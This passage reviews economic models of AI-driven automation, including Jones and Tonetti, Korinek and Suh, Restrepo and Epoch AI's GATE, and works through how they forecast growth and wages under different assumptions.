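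One of Coey's objections is that ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real inventors would focus on the bottlenecks, where profits are largest. Past inventors also had good reason to automate expensive tasks, so the historical automation rate already reflects some of this targeting. But the reward for it should grow as fewer tasks remain for people. In the model, people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 and earned 58 percent of income. If they earned the same share from only 5 percent of tasks, automating a typical one would be worth nearly four times as much relative to the size of the economy. Research in Jones and Tonetti's model cannot be aimed at particular tasks, so this larger reward cannot shift effort toward the remaining ones.

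Coey also suggests adding a separate stock of digital workers, which companies could enlarge by investing in AI. This would matter less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people at any task they do cheaply enough. Digital workers would speed up growth if they were good at many of the remaining tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines are a little worse at each successive task, so automation spreads gradually. An AI system that could learn most jobs about equally well would take over many of those tasks in a few years. Investment in AI could also grow much faster than the economy, whereas the model keeps total investment at 20 percent of output.

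The model also leaves out AI self-improvement. In it, better ideas lead to more research only by raising the output of the whole economy, a fixed share of which pays for research. An AI company that uses its systems to design better ones doesn't have to wait for GDP to rise. Coey proposes tracking AI ideas separately from other ideas, so that progress in AI could directly speed up further progress in AI. Jones and Tonetti's model has no variable for AI capabilities, so its slow acceleration is not evidence against a rapid takeoff in those capabilities.

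Coey's broadest objection is that the data come from decades when nothing like current AI existed. AI may change even the numbers that the model treats as fixed, such as how quickly ideas become harder to find, because it helps scientists search and combine earlier work. A moderate change in these numbers could alter the model's long-run behavior. Jones and Tonetti write the growth of ideas as R^λ × Q^φ, where R is research spending and Q is the stock of ideas, and they take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research. Changing φ to −1 would raise Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4 under past patterns, so growth would eventually explode.

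An explosion would still take a long time. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the number of years until it happens is 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate), which gives more than a century for an economy growing at 2 percent with a Φ of 1.4. Easier discovery would bring fast growth soon only if it also made machines improve much faster from the start. Coey offers only "anecdotes", not an estimate, of how much AI has changed discovery so far, and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

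Coey's last suggestion is to let people and machines work together on a task. In the model, better computers don't make workers any better at the tasks people still do. If AI helps a nurse or an electrician work faster, the bottleneck eases without automation. This matters most in the case where people always do 3 percent of tasks, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assumed to be 0.5 percent based on introspection.

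Jones and Tonetti do not seem to have replied to Coey directly. Coey was responding to their January draft, which had only the simulation based on past patterns. The computer-industry simulation in their March draft addresses part of Coey's criticism by dropping the assumption that machines will improve only as fast as they have on average. But it still uses the computer industry's record from 1987 to 2017, and it keeps the single stock of ideas and the fixed research share.

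Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), responds to a later draft, in which σ is 0.2 and the faster simulation reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. The post forecasts at least 30 percent by then. Its author expects robots to match typical human workers at general labor by around 2030 and thinks Jones's assumptions put this in the 2040s or later. In the author's view, this difference in timing explains nearly all of the gap, and Jones's model would give the higher growth rate if it used the earlier date. The value of σ stops mattering much once human labor is no longer the bottleneck.

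This correctly identifies the point of disagreement, but the post's evidence for the earlier date is uneven. It relies on a chart by the research organization METR showing AI completing longer and longer tasks, and asserts that the pattern will carry over to physical work. It also cites two papers on robot dexterity. AI has progressed very fast on computer work, but many of Jones and Tonetti's examples of slow tasks require manual work, and some also require a person's trust.

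### Jones's wider view

Jones is less skeptical about AI than the slower simulation might suggest. The essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026) opens by calling AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, even though US growth has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years. That would first require automating most of the weak links, the tasks that hold back output. Choosing which hypothesis to test is one such task, and computer users still do it themselves, although a desktop now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s.

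In the May slides, Jones illustrates the likely pace with self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years of work since a US government-sponsored race in 2005. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks the harms could arrive sooner than the benefits, because large gains require strengthening nearly every link in the chain, while an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one.

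In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the journal's managing editor wrote that the essay gives strong reasons to expect modest effects on growth for a decade or two. That is a fair description of the simulation based on past patterns, but not of the other simulation, in which growth is above 7 percent by 2030 in the May version. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of both, but they don't say which it will be closer to.

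## Whether human work has a maximum complexity

Jones and Tonetti simulate one economy in which people always have to do a few percent of tasks and another in which machines can eventually do them all, but nothing in their model favors either outcome. Korinek and Suh built their 2024 model around these two possibilities. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computation each one takes. In their model, if human work has a maximum complexity, growing computing power will eventually let machines do all of it, and if it has no maximum, there will always be some tasks that only people can do.

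### Automation against capital accumulation

Korinek and Suh divide jobs into very small tasks. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. This threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has. Korinek and Suh assume the pace of this rise, so automation is exogenous, and they don't estimate where any real task would rank in complexity.

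If Φ is the share of tasks below the threshold, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, output is

Y = A[Φ^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The country that produced only meals is the special case in which σ, A and Φ are all one half.

The formula holds while labor is scarce, meaning there are more than Φ/(1 − Φ) machines per worker. If machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the threshold is four machines per worker. Below that threshold, the tasks that only people can do cannot occupy the whole workforce, so some people have to compete with machines. All workers then earn the same as a machine, and output is A(K + L).

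This is why wages can fall before machines can do everything. At first, automating a task raises wages, because plentiful machines take over work that was tying up scarce labor. But the displaced workers crowd into fewer remaining tasks, and eventually this crowding lowers wages more than automation raises them. One of Korinek and Suh's examples assumes ten machines per worker and a σ of 0.2. Output keeps rising as machines become able to do more tasks, but wages rise only until that share reaches about 80 percent, then drop by about 85 percent before it reaches 91 percent.

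Building more machines pushes wages back up, because it makes the work that only people can do more valuable. Korinek calls this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can fall if automation moves too fast, even without full automation.

### The same threshold with and without a maximum

Suppose the meals country has 100 workers and 400 machines, and its work now consists of many tasks, half of which machines can do. Every decade, the number of machines doubles and the complexity threshold rises tenfold. If human work has no maximum complexity, each tenfold rise might let machines do a fifth of the tasks that only people can still do. If there is a maximum, each tenfold rise might let machines do another eighth of all tasks, so that after 40 years no tasks are left that only people can do.

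| Year | Human-only tasks, no maximum | Output | Wage | Human-only tasks, with a maximum | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 160 | 1.3 | 50% | 160 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 244 | 1.9 | 37.5% | 264 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 32% | 381 | 3.0 | 25% | 512 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 26% | 604 | 4.8 | 12.5% | 1,264 | 5.0 |
| 35 | 23% | 763 | 6.1 | 6% | 2,143 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 20% | 965 | 7.8 | none | 3,250 | 0.5 |

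For the first 30 years, wages are almost the same with and without a maximum, though slightly higher with one. With a maximum, wages peak soon after year 30, when only people do about 12 percent of tasks, and then collapse. By year 39 a worker earns no more than a machine. Output in year 40 is more than three times what it is without a maximum, but workers receive less than 2 percent of it. The gap in output would be wider if the richer economy also built more machines.

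### The four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. They base their dates for full automation on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who conjectured in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Complexity of human work | Long-run growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | no maximum; machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | about 2% a year | rise roughly in line with output |
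| Baseline AGI | maximum, reached in 20 years | 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | maximum, reached in 5 years | 18% a year, with an earlier takeoff | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | machines quickly take over many tasks, but the rest have no maximum | no figure given | collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages recover because the economy eventually builds enough machines to make labor scarce again.

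Articles that quote 18 percent growth and a wage collapse from this paper are therefore right about both, but the 18 percent also depends on assumptions other than AGI. Once labor is no longer scarce, the model's growth rate is (A − ρ − δ)/η. Korinek and Suh assume that each year a machine produces half its value (A = 0.5), a tenth of machines wear out (δ = 0.1), and people discount the future by 4 percent (ρ = 0.04). They set η, which measures how reluctant people are to postpone consumption, at 2. This gives (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18 percent. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8 percent.

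The rate also requires people to save 56 percent of output. Jones and Tonetti keep investment at 20 percent, and at that level Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy would eventually stop growing, because all its investment would go into replacing worn-out machines. People would have good reason to save more if machines earned such high returns, but 56 percent is nearly three times Jones and Tonetti's figure.

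The same parameters determine the size of the wage collapse. Wages fall from 1.40 to 0.5 in the model's units, or to just over a third of their initial level. Workers may still receive income from capital, which the model counts separately.

### When wages rise forever

Without a maximum, the result depends on how quickly tasks thin out at higher levels of complexity. Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, whose tail gets thinner but never ends. The parameter λ measures how thin the tail is, and g is the growth rate of the threshold. Their product, λg, is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Wages rise forever if λg is below (A − ρ − δ)/η, which is again 18 percent with these parameters. A thick tail and a slow threshold both lower λg, so Korinek and Suh also state the condition as automation that proceeds "sufficiently slowly".

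| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 20% | none, after a collapse | 18% |

Up to 9 percent, the pace of automation limits growth, so faster automation benefits everyone. Beyond that, the economy can't build machines fast enough to keep up, and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. (The paper gives a limit of one for the range between 9 and 18 percent, which must be a slip, since wages there grow more slowly than output.)

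An economy can therefore grow at 18 percent a year whether or not human work has a maximum complexity. Growth is slow in the business-as-usual scenario because Korinek and Suh assume an automation rate of 1 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in US private business has been 1.7 percent a year since 1950, which would give growth of 3.4 percent a year in this model.

Wages can't keep rising forever if production depends on an input in fixed supply. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed supply of minerals, which accounts for a tenth of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though human work still has no maximum complexity. Each new machine adds less output because the same minerals are spread across more machines, so investment slows and automation outpaces capital accumulation. If AI also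 automates research, better technology can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both fixed inputs and automated research to matter but don't combine them in one model.

### The case for a limit

The argument for a maximum is that a human brain performs a limited amount of computation, so there must be a limit to how complex a task any person can do. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) describes this view and the opposing one, that the brain's abilities are effectively unbounded, without choosing between them. He gives business as usual and each of the two AGI scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent.

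The finite-brain argument is hard to answer if taken literally. Teams can solve problems that no single person could, but each member's contribution is still the work of one brain. But the argument doesn't show how far away the limit is. Machines might need far more computation than a brain for the same task, and an economy far below the maximum behaves much like one with no maximum. The endless tail could therefore be wrong in principle and still be a good approximation for several decades.

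People also differ in the most complex task they can do. In an extension of the model, Korinek and Suh let automation reach some workers' limits before others'. If a few people can do arbitrarily complex work, their incomes may rise without limit while a growing majority earns only what a machine would cost to do the same work.

### Whether new tasks will keep people employed

Korinek and Suh assume a fixed set of tasks, whereas real economies keep producing new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo model this process in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). Automation makes labor cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks for people. Automation and task creation can then balance each other indefinitely. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing everything in their model too.

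The best evidence on new work comes from the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their jobs. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive lists and estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. These figures are approximate because the Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If half the titles in an occupation are new, the calculation assigns half its workers to them.

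The rate at which new work appears is harder to establish. Using the same data, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that titles added in the previous decade rose from 3.8 percent of labor input in 1990 to 11.4 percent in 2000. Titles added over the following 18 years made up 9.9 percent in 2018. An earlier study by Lin compared the lists differently and found that the share of new work fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000.

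Autor and colleagues also matched job descriptions to the text of US patents. New work appeared in occupations where inventions improved or extended what workers produce, but inventions that replaced workers' tasks did not lead to new work in the same occupations. Automation's harm to demand for labor has grown since 1980, while the benefit from the other inventions has not. These findings give limited support to the idea that automation itself creates new work to replace the work it removes, although new tasks could still appear in other parts of the economy.

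New job titles don't necessarily involve new abilities, either. Autor and colleagues' own examples include fingernail technicians, whose title reflects a larger market for an old activity, and solar photovoltaic electricians, whose title reflects new expertise in an old trade. A passage quoted in Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* makes a similar point about prompt engineering. The job is new, but people already did its steps, such as deciding what they want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it. When jobs are broken down this finely, innovation mostly recombines old tasks.

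A new job therefore protects wages only if it includes something machines can't yet do. In the past, new jobs usually did for a while, because somebody had to design a machine for each new task. An AI system that could do everything people can would be able to do a new job as soon as it existed. Nottingham adds that high wages for the remaining human work would be a reason to automate it. Korinek and Suh's endless-tail scenario leaves out this incentive because it fixes the pace of automation in advance.

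New tasks also matter more for wages than for growth. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share of income settles at about 40 percent if AI creates no new work for people and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. Output is slightly lower in the second case, because workers save less than owners of capital. The simulation assumes people will do the new tasks, so it can't show whether they would.

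### Work that stays human by preference

People may want a human priest, judge or lawmaker even if a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and consider a government that reserves enough of them to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government begins to hold back automation in year 14. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

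Korinek and Suh doubt that every such preference would last. If AI judges proved fairer than human ones, it might become hard to defend leaving cases to humans. The preference for human athletes is more durable. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that spectators value human struggle and achievement, which no amount of computing can supply.

The loss of output in the nostalgic-jobs simulation is enormous because the simulation assumes that every task is essential, so priests limit output as cooks did in the meals country. A shortage of priests seems unlikely to stop an economy from making more cars.

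### Essential and inessential work under AGI

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) removes that assumption in *We Won’t be Missed*. He starts from the arrival of AGI and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand, or become infinitely valuable, for output to keep growing. This is broader than the usual meaning of "bottleneck" because it includes work that machines already do. His examples are food production, energy, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and might include crafts, hospitality, judging and academic economics.

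In this model, a unit of work takes either one unit of labor or α units of compute, where α depends on the kind of work. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, though it can be very large. Restrepo applies this even to therapy, arguing that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. Compute grows without limit at a pace he assumes.

Machines then end up doing all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. Suppose people kept one essential task to themselves. Everything else would expand while that task stayed fixed, and its value would rise until it paid to use some compute there as well. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because using compute for it is never worthwhile. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output approaches

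Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is compute and H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers. This has the same form as Korinek and Suh's A(K + L). Once Q is much larger than H, output grows as fast as compute. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so by this measure all the world's computers are equivalent to at most 100,000 brains. Growth would follow compute only after an enormous further increase.

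Wages stop rising with output, so labor's share of income approaches zero as the economy grows. If doing a nurse's job takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit adds $50 to output, the nurse earns $50,000 however rich the economy becomes. People who still do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would replace them.

If AGI also does research, long-run growth is (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth doesn't explode, because compute grows at a fixed rate no matter how much output is available to invest in it. Thompson and colleagues urge modelers to explain where the compute comes from.

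Restrepo finds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results start from different economies. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute at all. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so competitive wages outside the zone can't be lower. Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines that already do 61 percent of tasks and make human labor more valuable. Their wage after the collapse, 0.5, is exactly what they would earn in the same model if machines could do nothing. Neither result means that today's workers would gain.

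Thompson and colleagues make the same objection about starting points. Restrepo notes that his argument can fail if production also depends on other finite inputs, such as land and energy, because a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AGI to help expand their supply.

Thompson and colleagues argue that even Restrepo's definition of AGI is stricter than unlimited growth requires. Output can grow without limit once machines can do enough kinds of work to sustain it, even if they can never do the rest. A growth forecast therefore depends less on whether all human work has a maximum complexity than on whether the work needed to sustain growth does.

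### If some physical work stays out of reach

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) considers an economy in which some essential work is physical and much harder to automate. It differs from Restrepo's model by allowing the cost of automating some essential physical tasks to be infinite. Bara presents the change as dropping an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo already allows costs to differ.

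People then keep a share of income equal to the share of physical work in production, β (a different β from Restrepo's). The growth rate is

(1 − β) × growth of compute + β × growth of labor and its productivity.

If physical work is half of production and compute grows about 20 percent a year, as Bara assumes, output grows 10 percent a year even if the number of workers and their productivity never change. That is fast for an economy that can never automate half its work, but it depends on setting σ to 1 when combining the two kinds of work. With σ below 1, growth would slow toward the rate at which people improve at physical work, as it does when Jones and Tonetti reserve 3 percent of tasks for people.

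Bara also gives an example in which physical work can be automated, but only with a very large amount of computing power. Machines can take over the cognitive half of production after 11.5 years and the physical half after 92. These dates can't be used as forecasts, because the example sets the whole world's computing power against a workforce of half a million people and seems to treat the amount of computing available per second as the amount available per year. Correcting only the time unit reduces the 92 years to about 6. Also raising the workforce to 3.5 billion, roughly the world's, makes it about 50 years. With both corrections, it would be 7 years if total computing power grew fourfold annually, as Korinek estimated for the leading AI systems.

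## Models that start from computing power

Restrepo and Bara both assume a growth rate for computing power. But if computers can do people's jobs, adding computers raises output, and the economy can spend the extra output on more computers. Computing power should therefore grow faster when output does. Takeoff modelers build their models around this feedback, and it is their strongest argument for growth of 30 percent a year or more.

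### Output that buys more workers

Erdil and Besiroglu set out the argument in a simple form: output buys more AI workers, who produce more output.

How fast this loop runs depends on returns to scale. Let X be the economy's stock of machines and AI workers, and suppose the economy spends a share s of its output Y on adding to that stock. If Y = aX^d, then

growth of output = d × growth of X = d × sY/X = d·s·a·X^(d−1).

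Under constant returns, d equals 1, so doubling the inputs doubles output. X then drops out of the formula and growth stays at s × a, as in the meals country, which grew 10 percent every year once machines could cook. Under increasing returns, d is above 1 and the growth rate rises as X grows. If d is 2, the growth rate doubles every time the inputs double, and output eventually becomes infinite, as in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation.

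Knowledge could create increasing returns to scale. A second copy of every factory and worker should roughly double output without new ideas, and any new idea can then be used in both copies. Ideas do get harder to find, however. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in which research that grows 1 percent a year raises productivity by 0.32 percent a year. Growth accelerates if 0.32 plus the exponent on inputs that can accumulate is more than 1. With human workers, only machines accumulate, and their exponent is about 0.3. The sum is about 0.62, so the feedback fades and lasting growth needs a growing population. AI workers can accumulate too, which raises the exponent to about 1 and the sum to about 1.32. Growth would then accelerate even if copying every machine and worker fell somewhat short of doubling output.

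This condition doesn't determine how soon growth would reach 30 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's model, economies past a similar threshold take from about 40 years to more than a century to explode.

For the constant-returns version, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth, leaving out wear and tear, is about 1,262 × s / c^0.7, where c is the cost in dollars of the computing equipment that does one worker's job. They put c at $15,000, assuming that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that AI software can match its efficiency. The table below uses their formulas to show the effect of one change at a time.

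| Assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $15,000 per AI worker, 20 percent saving, no wear | 30% |
| Computing becomes ten times cheaper | 150% |
| A brain's work takes ten times as much computing | 6% |
| Each AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | 7% |
| Investment takes two years to move halfway to its new level | 19% |
| All equipment wears out at 30 percent a year | 0% |

The last row matters because Erdil and Besiroglu's own cost estimate assumes that chips last three years. They acknowledge that with chips wearing out this fast, a country would have to save 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have, to grow 30 percent a year. They also call the effect of investment delays minor, but a fall from 30 to 19 percent is not minor. Their best reply is that computing gets cheaper. They estimate that its price halves every 2.5 years, so a tenfold fall would take a little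 over eight years. That would bring growth back to at least 30 percent in every row except the one with robots. Growth there would reach only about 8 percent unless robots also became cheaper, because they make up most of the cost.

Growth can be explosive for a while even if AI doesn't do every job. Suppose people keep a share f of tasks, all workers move to those tasks, and AI supplies unlimited labor for the rest. Output then rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). If people keep 10 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, the economy becomes 100 times as large. This is a one-time increase, but growth would average 58 percent a year if it took a decade and 26 percent if it took two. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the others, partly because AI labor would not be unlimited. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers.

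Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the criticism that copying workers differs from making people richer. Doubling the human population might double output because there would be twice as many people to feed and house. AI workers would instead have to raise consumption per person, which may be harder without better products. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in most countries, lifting everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times with existing technology.

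They think regulation is a credible obstacle but has only a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, because the gains from evading it would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans. Overall, they think that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth is about as likely as not before the century ends.

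### From Davidson's reports to GATE

The idea is older than today's AI systems. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent once machines do most jobs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, developed the increasing-returns argument in a 2021 report, which outside experts reviewed. Davidson argued that for most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke around 1900, when birth rates fell as countries grew richer. AI could restore it by letting investment increase the supply of ideas, as population growth used to do. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of the report, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

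The 2021 report was about what would happen once AI could replace labor. Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, added a model of how AI could reach that point. In it, AI can do more tasks as developers train it with more effective compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic). The "FLOP gap" is the difference between the compute at which AI starts to matter for the economy and the compute at which it can do everything. A narrow gap means AI goes quickly from minor uses to full automation.

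Davidson also estimated that from 2006 to 2022, every 1 percent increase in cumulative spending on computer chip research came with a 5.2 percent increase in the computing a dollar could buy. Bloom and colleagues' equivalent figure for the whole economy is 0.32 percent, so chips improved about 16 times as much for the same proportional increase in research effort. An economy that came to depend on computers for its labor would therefore rely on an input that improves unusually fast.

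*GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), combines Davidson's approach with a standard growth model. Its main addition is that investment responds to what AI is expected to earn. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed it for Epoch AI, thinks it does better than earlier models, including Davidson's, at showing how money earned from automation pays for new chip factories.

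### GATE's loop

GATE simulates the world economy year by year from 2025, when output is $110 trillion. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everyone, divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, research on chips and research on algorithms. The planner tries to make people's consumption over time as valuable to them as possible. By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate every task.

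Spending on chips adds to the world's stock of computing power, but with *GATE*'s default settings, buying as many chips in one year as the world already has costs ten times as much per chip as buying a few. Chips also wear out at a rate of 30 percent a year. Research initially raises the computing a dollar buys by 27.5 percent a year and the efficiency of algorithms by 70 percent a year. Better algorithms improve every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only with new purchases. The economist Ben Golub, who also reviewed the model for Epoch AI, singles out this distinction as realistic, important for investment and, to his knowledge, new. Progress slows as efficiency nears assumed limits of 100,000 times its starting level for chips and 10,000 times for algorithms.

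Chips and algorithms together determine effective compute, which the planner divides between training AI systems and running them. Training determines which tasks AI can do. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, when AI can do about 10 percent of tasks. That share starts to rise when the largest run reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP. Developers can also let a system work longer on a hard problem, which can substitute for up to about 300 times as much training.

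The compute left for running AI determines the number of digital workers. Each needs 10^15 FLOP a year to do the easiest task and 10^24 to do the hardest, a billion times as much. Digital workers can do only the automated tasks, while people move freely to the others. Capital and the combined labor of people and AI produce output, the planner reinvests some of it, and the cycle repeats.

GATE's default σ is about 0.61, so lagging tasks limit output less than in Jones and Tonetti's model, where σ is 0.3. GATE holds total factor productivity constant, so it fits the constant-returns case in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. Growth rises as AI takes over tasks and computing gets cheaper, then levels off after full automation.

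### Fast growth before full automation

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the default simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, had expected explosive growth but were surprised that it arrived so early. They add that growth usually still accelerates a lot even when bottlenecks are much tighter.

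These growth rates depend heavily on how fast the planner automates tasks, as well as on how many it automates. With σ at 0.61 and 30 percent of tasks automated, unlimited AI labor could make the economy at most about 2.5 times as large as it would be without AI. Reaching that limit in five years would take growth of 20 percent a year, compared with less than 5 percent a year if it took 20 years. The limit rises to nearly 6 times at 50 percent automation and to 21 times at 70 percent, so later stages leave much more room for fast growth.

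Potlogea and Ho turned on all three of GATE's optional settings for slowing growth. With these on, simulated growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

The "R&D wedge" reflects that companies don't capture all the benefits of their research, because competitors learn from it. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, so the planner counts each research dollar as ten cents. This slows progress only modestly, because research in GATE has steep diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.14, cutting the research budget by 90 percent lowers the rate of progress by only 28 percent.

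Investor uncertainty removes the planner's perfect foresight. In Potlogea and Ho's run, investors start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can do all of them. They invest less until AI passes 30 percent, when they learn that full automation is possible. When AI can do 40 percent of tasks, the earlier uncertainty lowers growth only because they invested less before.

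The brake on labor assumes that displaced workers never move to another task, so the remaining tasks get no extra workers and the bottlenecks tighten. At 40 percent automation, unlimited AI labor could then make the economy at most 2.2 times as large, compared with 3.7 times if workers can move. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since many people would find other work. That makes the 12 percent result more impressive.

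### The missing $25 trillion

In GATE's default simulation, the world invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of its output. The *GATE* paper puts actual spending on computing at around $200 billion a year, less than a hundredth of that. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, puts the simulated investment at nearly $20 trillion and calls it unrealistic. The world economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027 in the simulation, which Potlogea and Ho consider "extremely unlikely". The hosts of the economics podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* said the growth figure astonished them.

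The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their jobs would capture much of that value. If spending more now brings full automation even a few years closer, a very large investment can pay for itself.

Potlogea and Ho looked for reasons why real investors behave differently. Adding the R&D wedge barely changes investment in 2025, as its small effect on research would suggest. Adding investor uncertainty as well lowers AI investment to about 15 percent of world output, which is still some $16 trillion. They suggest several further reasons:

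- investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits;
- some physical tasks may be expensive to automate;
- people tend to avoid unfamiliar risks, follow the crowd and assume that the future will resemble the past;
- the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Potlogea and Ho can't tell which matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against AI's possible harms. Golub doubts that AI research is clearly underfunded, because companies also ignore risks to other people, so slower development might be better for society.

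The gap between predicted and actual investment is at least as much evidence against the model. Investors have strong reasons to find hugely profitable projects, yet they have made only a small fraction of the investment GATE predicts. Adding doubt about whether full automation is possible lowers that prediction by only about a third, so most of the error must come from something else. The error also affects the growth results, since automation is fast in GATE largely because the planner spends so much on it. If actual investment builds up over decades, the economy could reach 30 percent automation with growth well below 20 percent. But slower investment would only delay full automation in GATE, and the loop would still produce fast growth then.

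### Criticism from both sides

Skeptics object that GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy and the robots that AI would need for physical work. In the model, a digital worker can replace a plumber as soon as there is enough compute. The model also ignores market power, which might lead AI companies to supply less labor at higher prices. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that it omits regulatory, legal and social friction, which matters most for predictions in which AI does not take off quickly. Golub doubts the predictions mainly because σ never changes. AI that starts by helping experienced professionals may later replace or supervise them, so people and machines could go from complementing each other to competing.

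Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious because they expect AI systems to improve their own software without waiting for more chips or a richer economy. In GATE, research progress depends on how much money the planner spends, and AI doesn't do the research directly. Potlogea and Ho calculate that in GATE, the whole economy would have to grow by more than 1,000 percent a year for software efficiency to rise by several factors of ten in a year. Coey made a similar criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model, so both models leave out AI improving its own software, even though their forecasts are very different.

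GATE also leaves out the effect of AI on the rest of science and technology. Including it would bring back increasing returns, and growth would then accelerate without limit. The *GATE* paper explains that this would make the planner's problem very hard to solve, and that the omission may make the growth forecasts too low.

Given these omissions, Potlogea and Ho think no one can justify putting the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent. They find confident skepticism harder to understand, because adding AI to a standard growth model produces a large acceleration more often than not.

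In December 2026, Epoch AI's documentation for the model still listed the main default settings from the 2025 paper. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and as more useful for understanding how automation might unfold than for their exact numbers. It identifies the returns to chip and software research, the FLOP gap, and the training compute needed for full automation as being among the most important settings. The default for training compute, 10^36.5 FLOP, comes from a 2020 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates partly on the human brain and on evolution. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP plausible, and the top of that range is 100 million times the bottom.

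## Whether a model should derive AI's abilities from computing power

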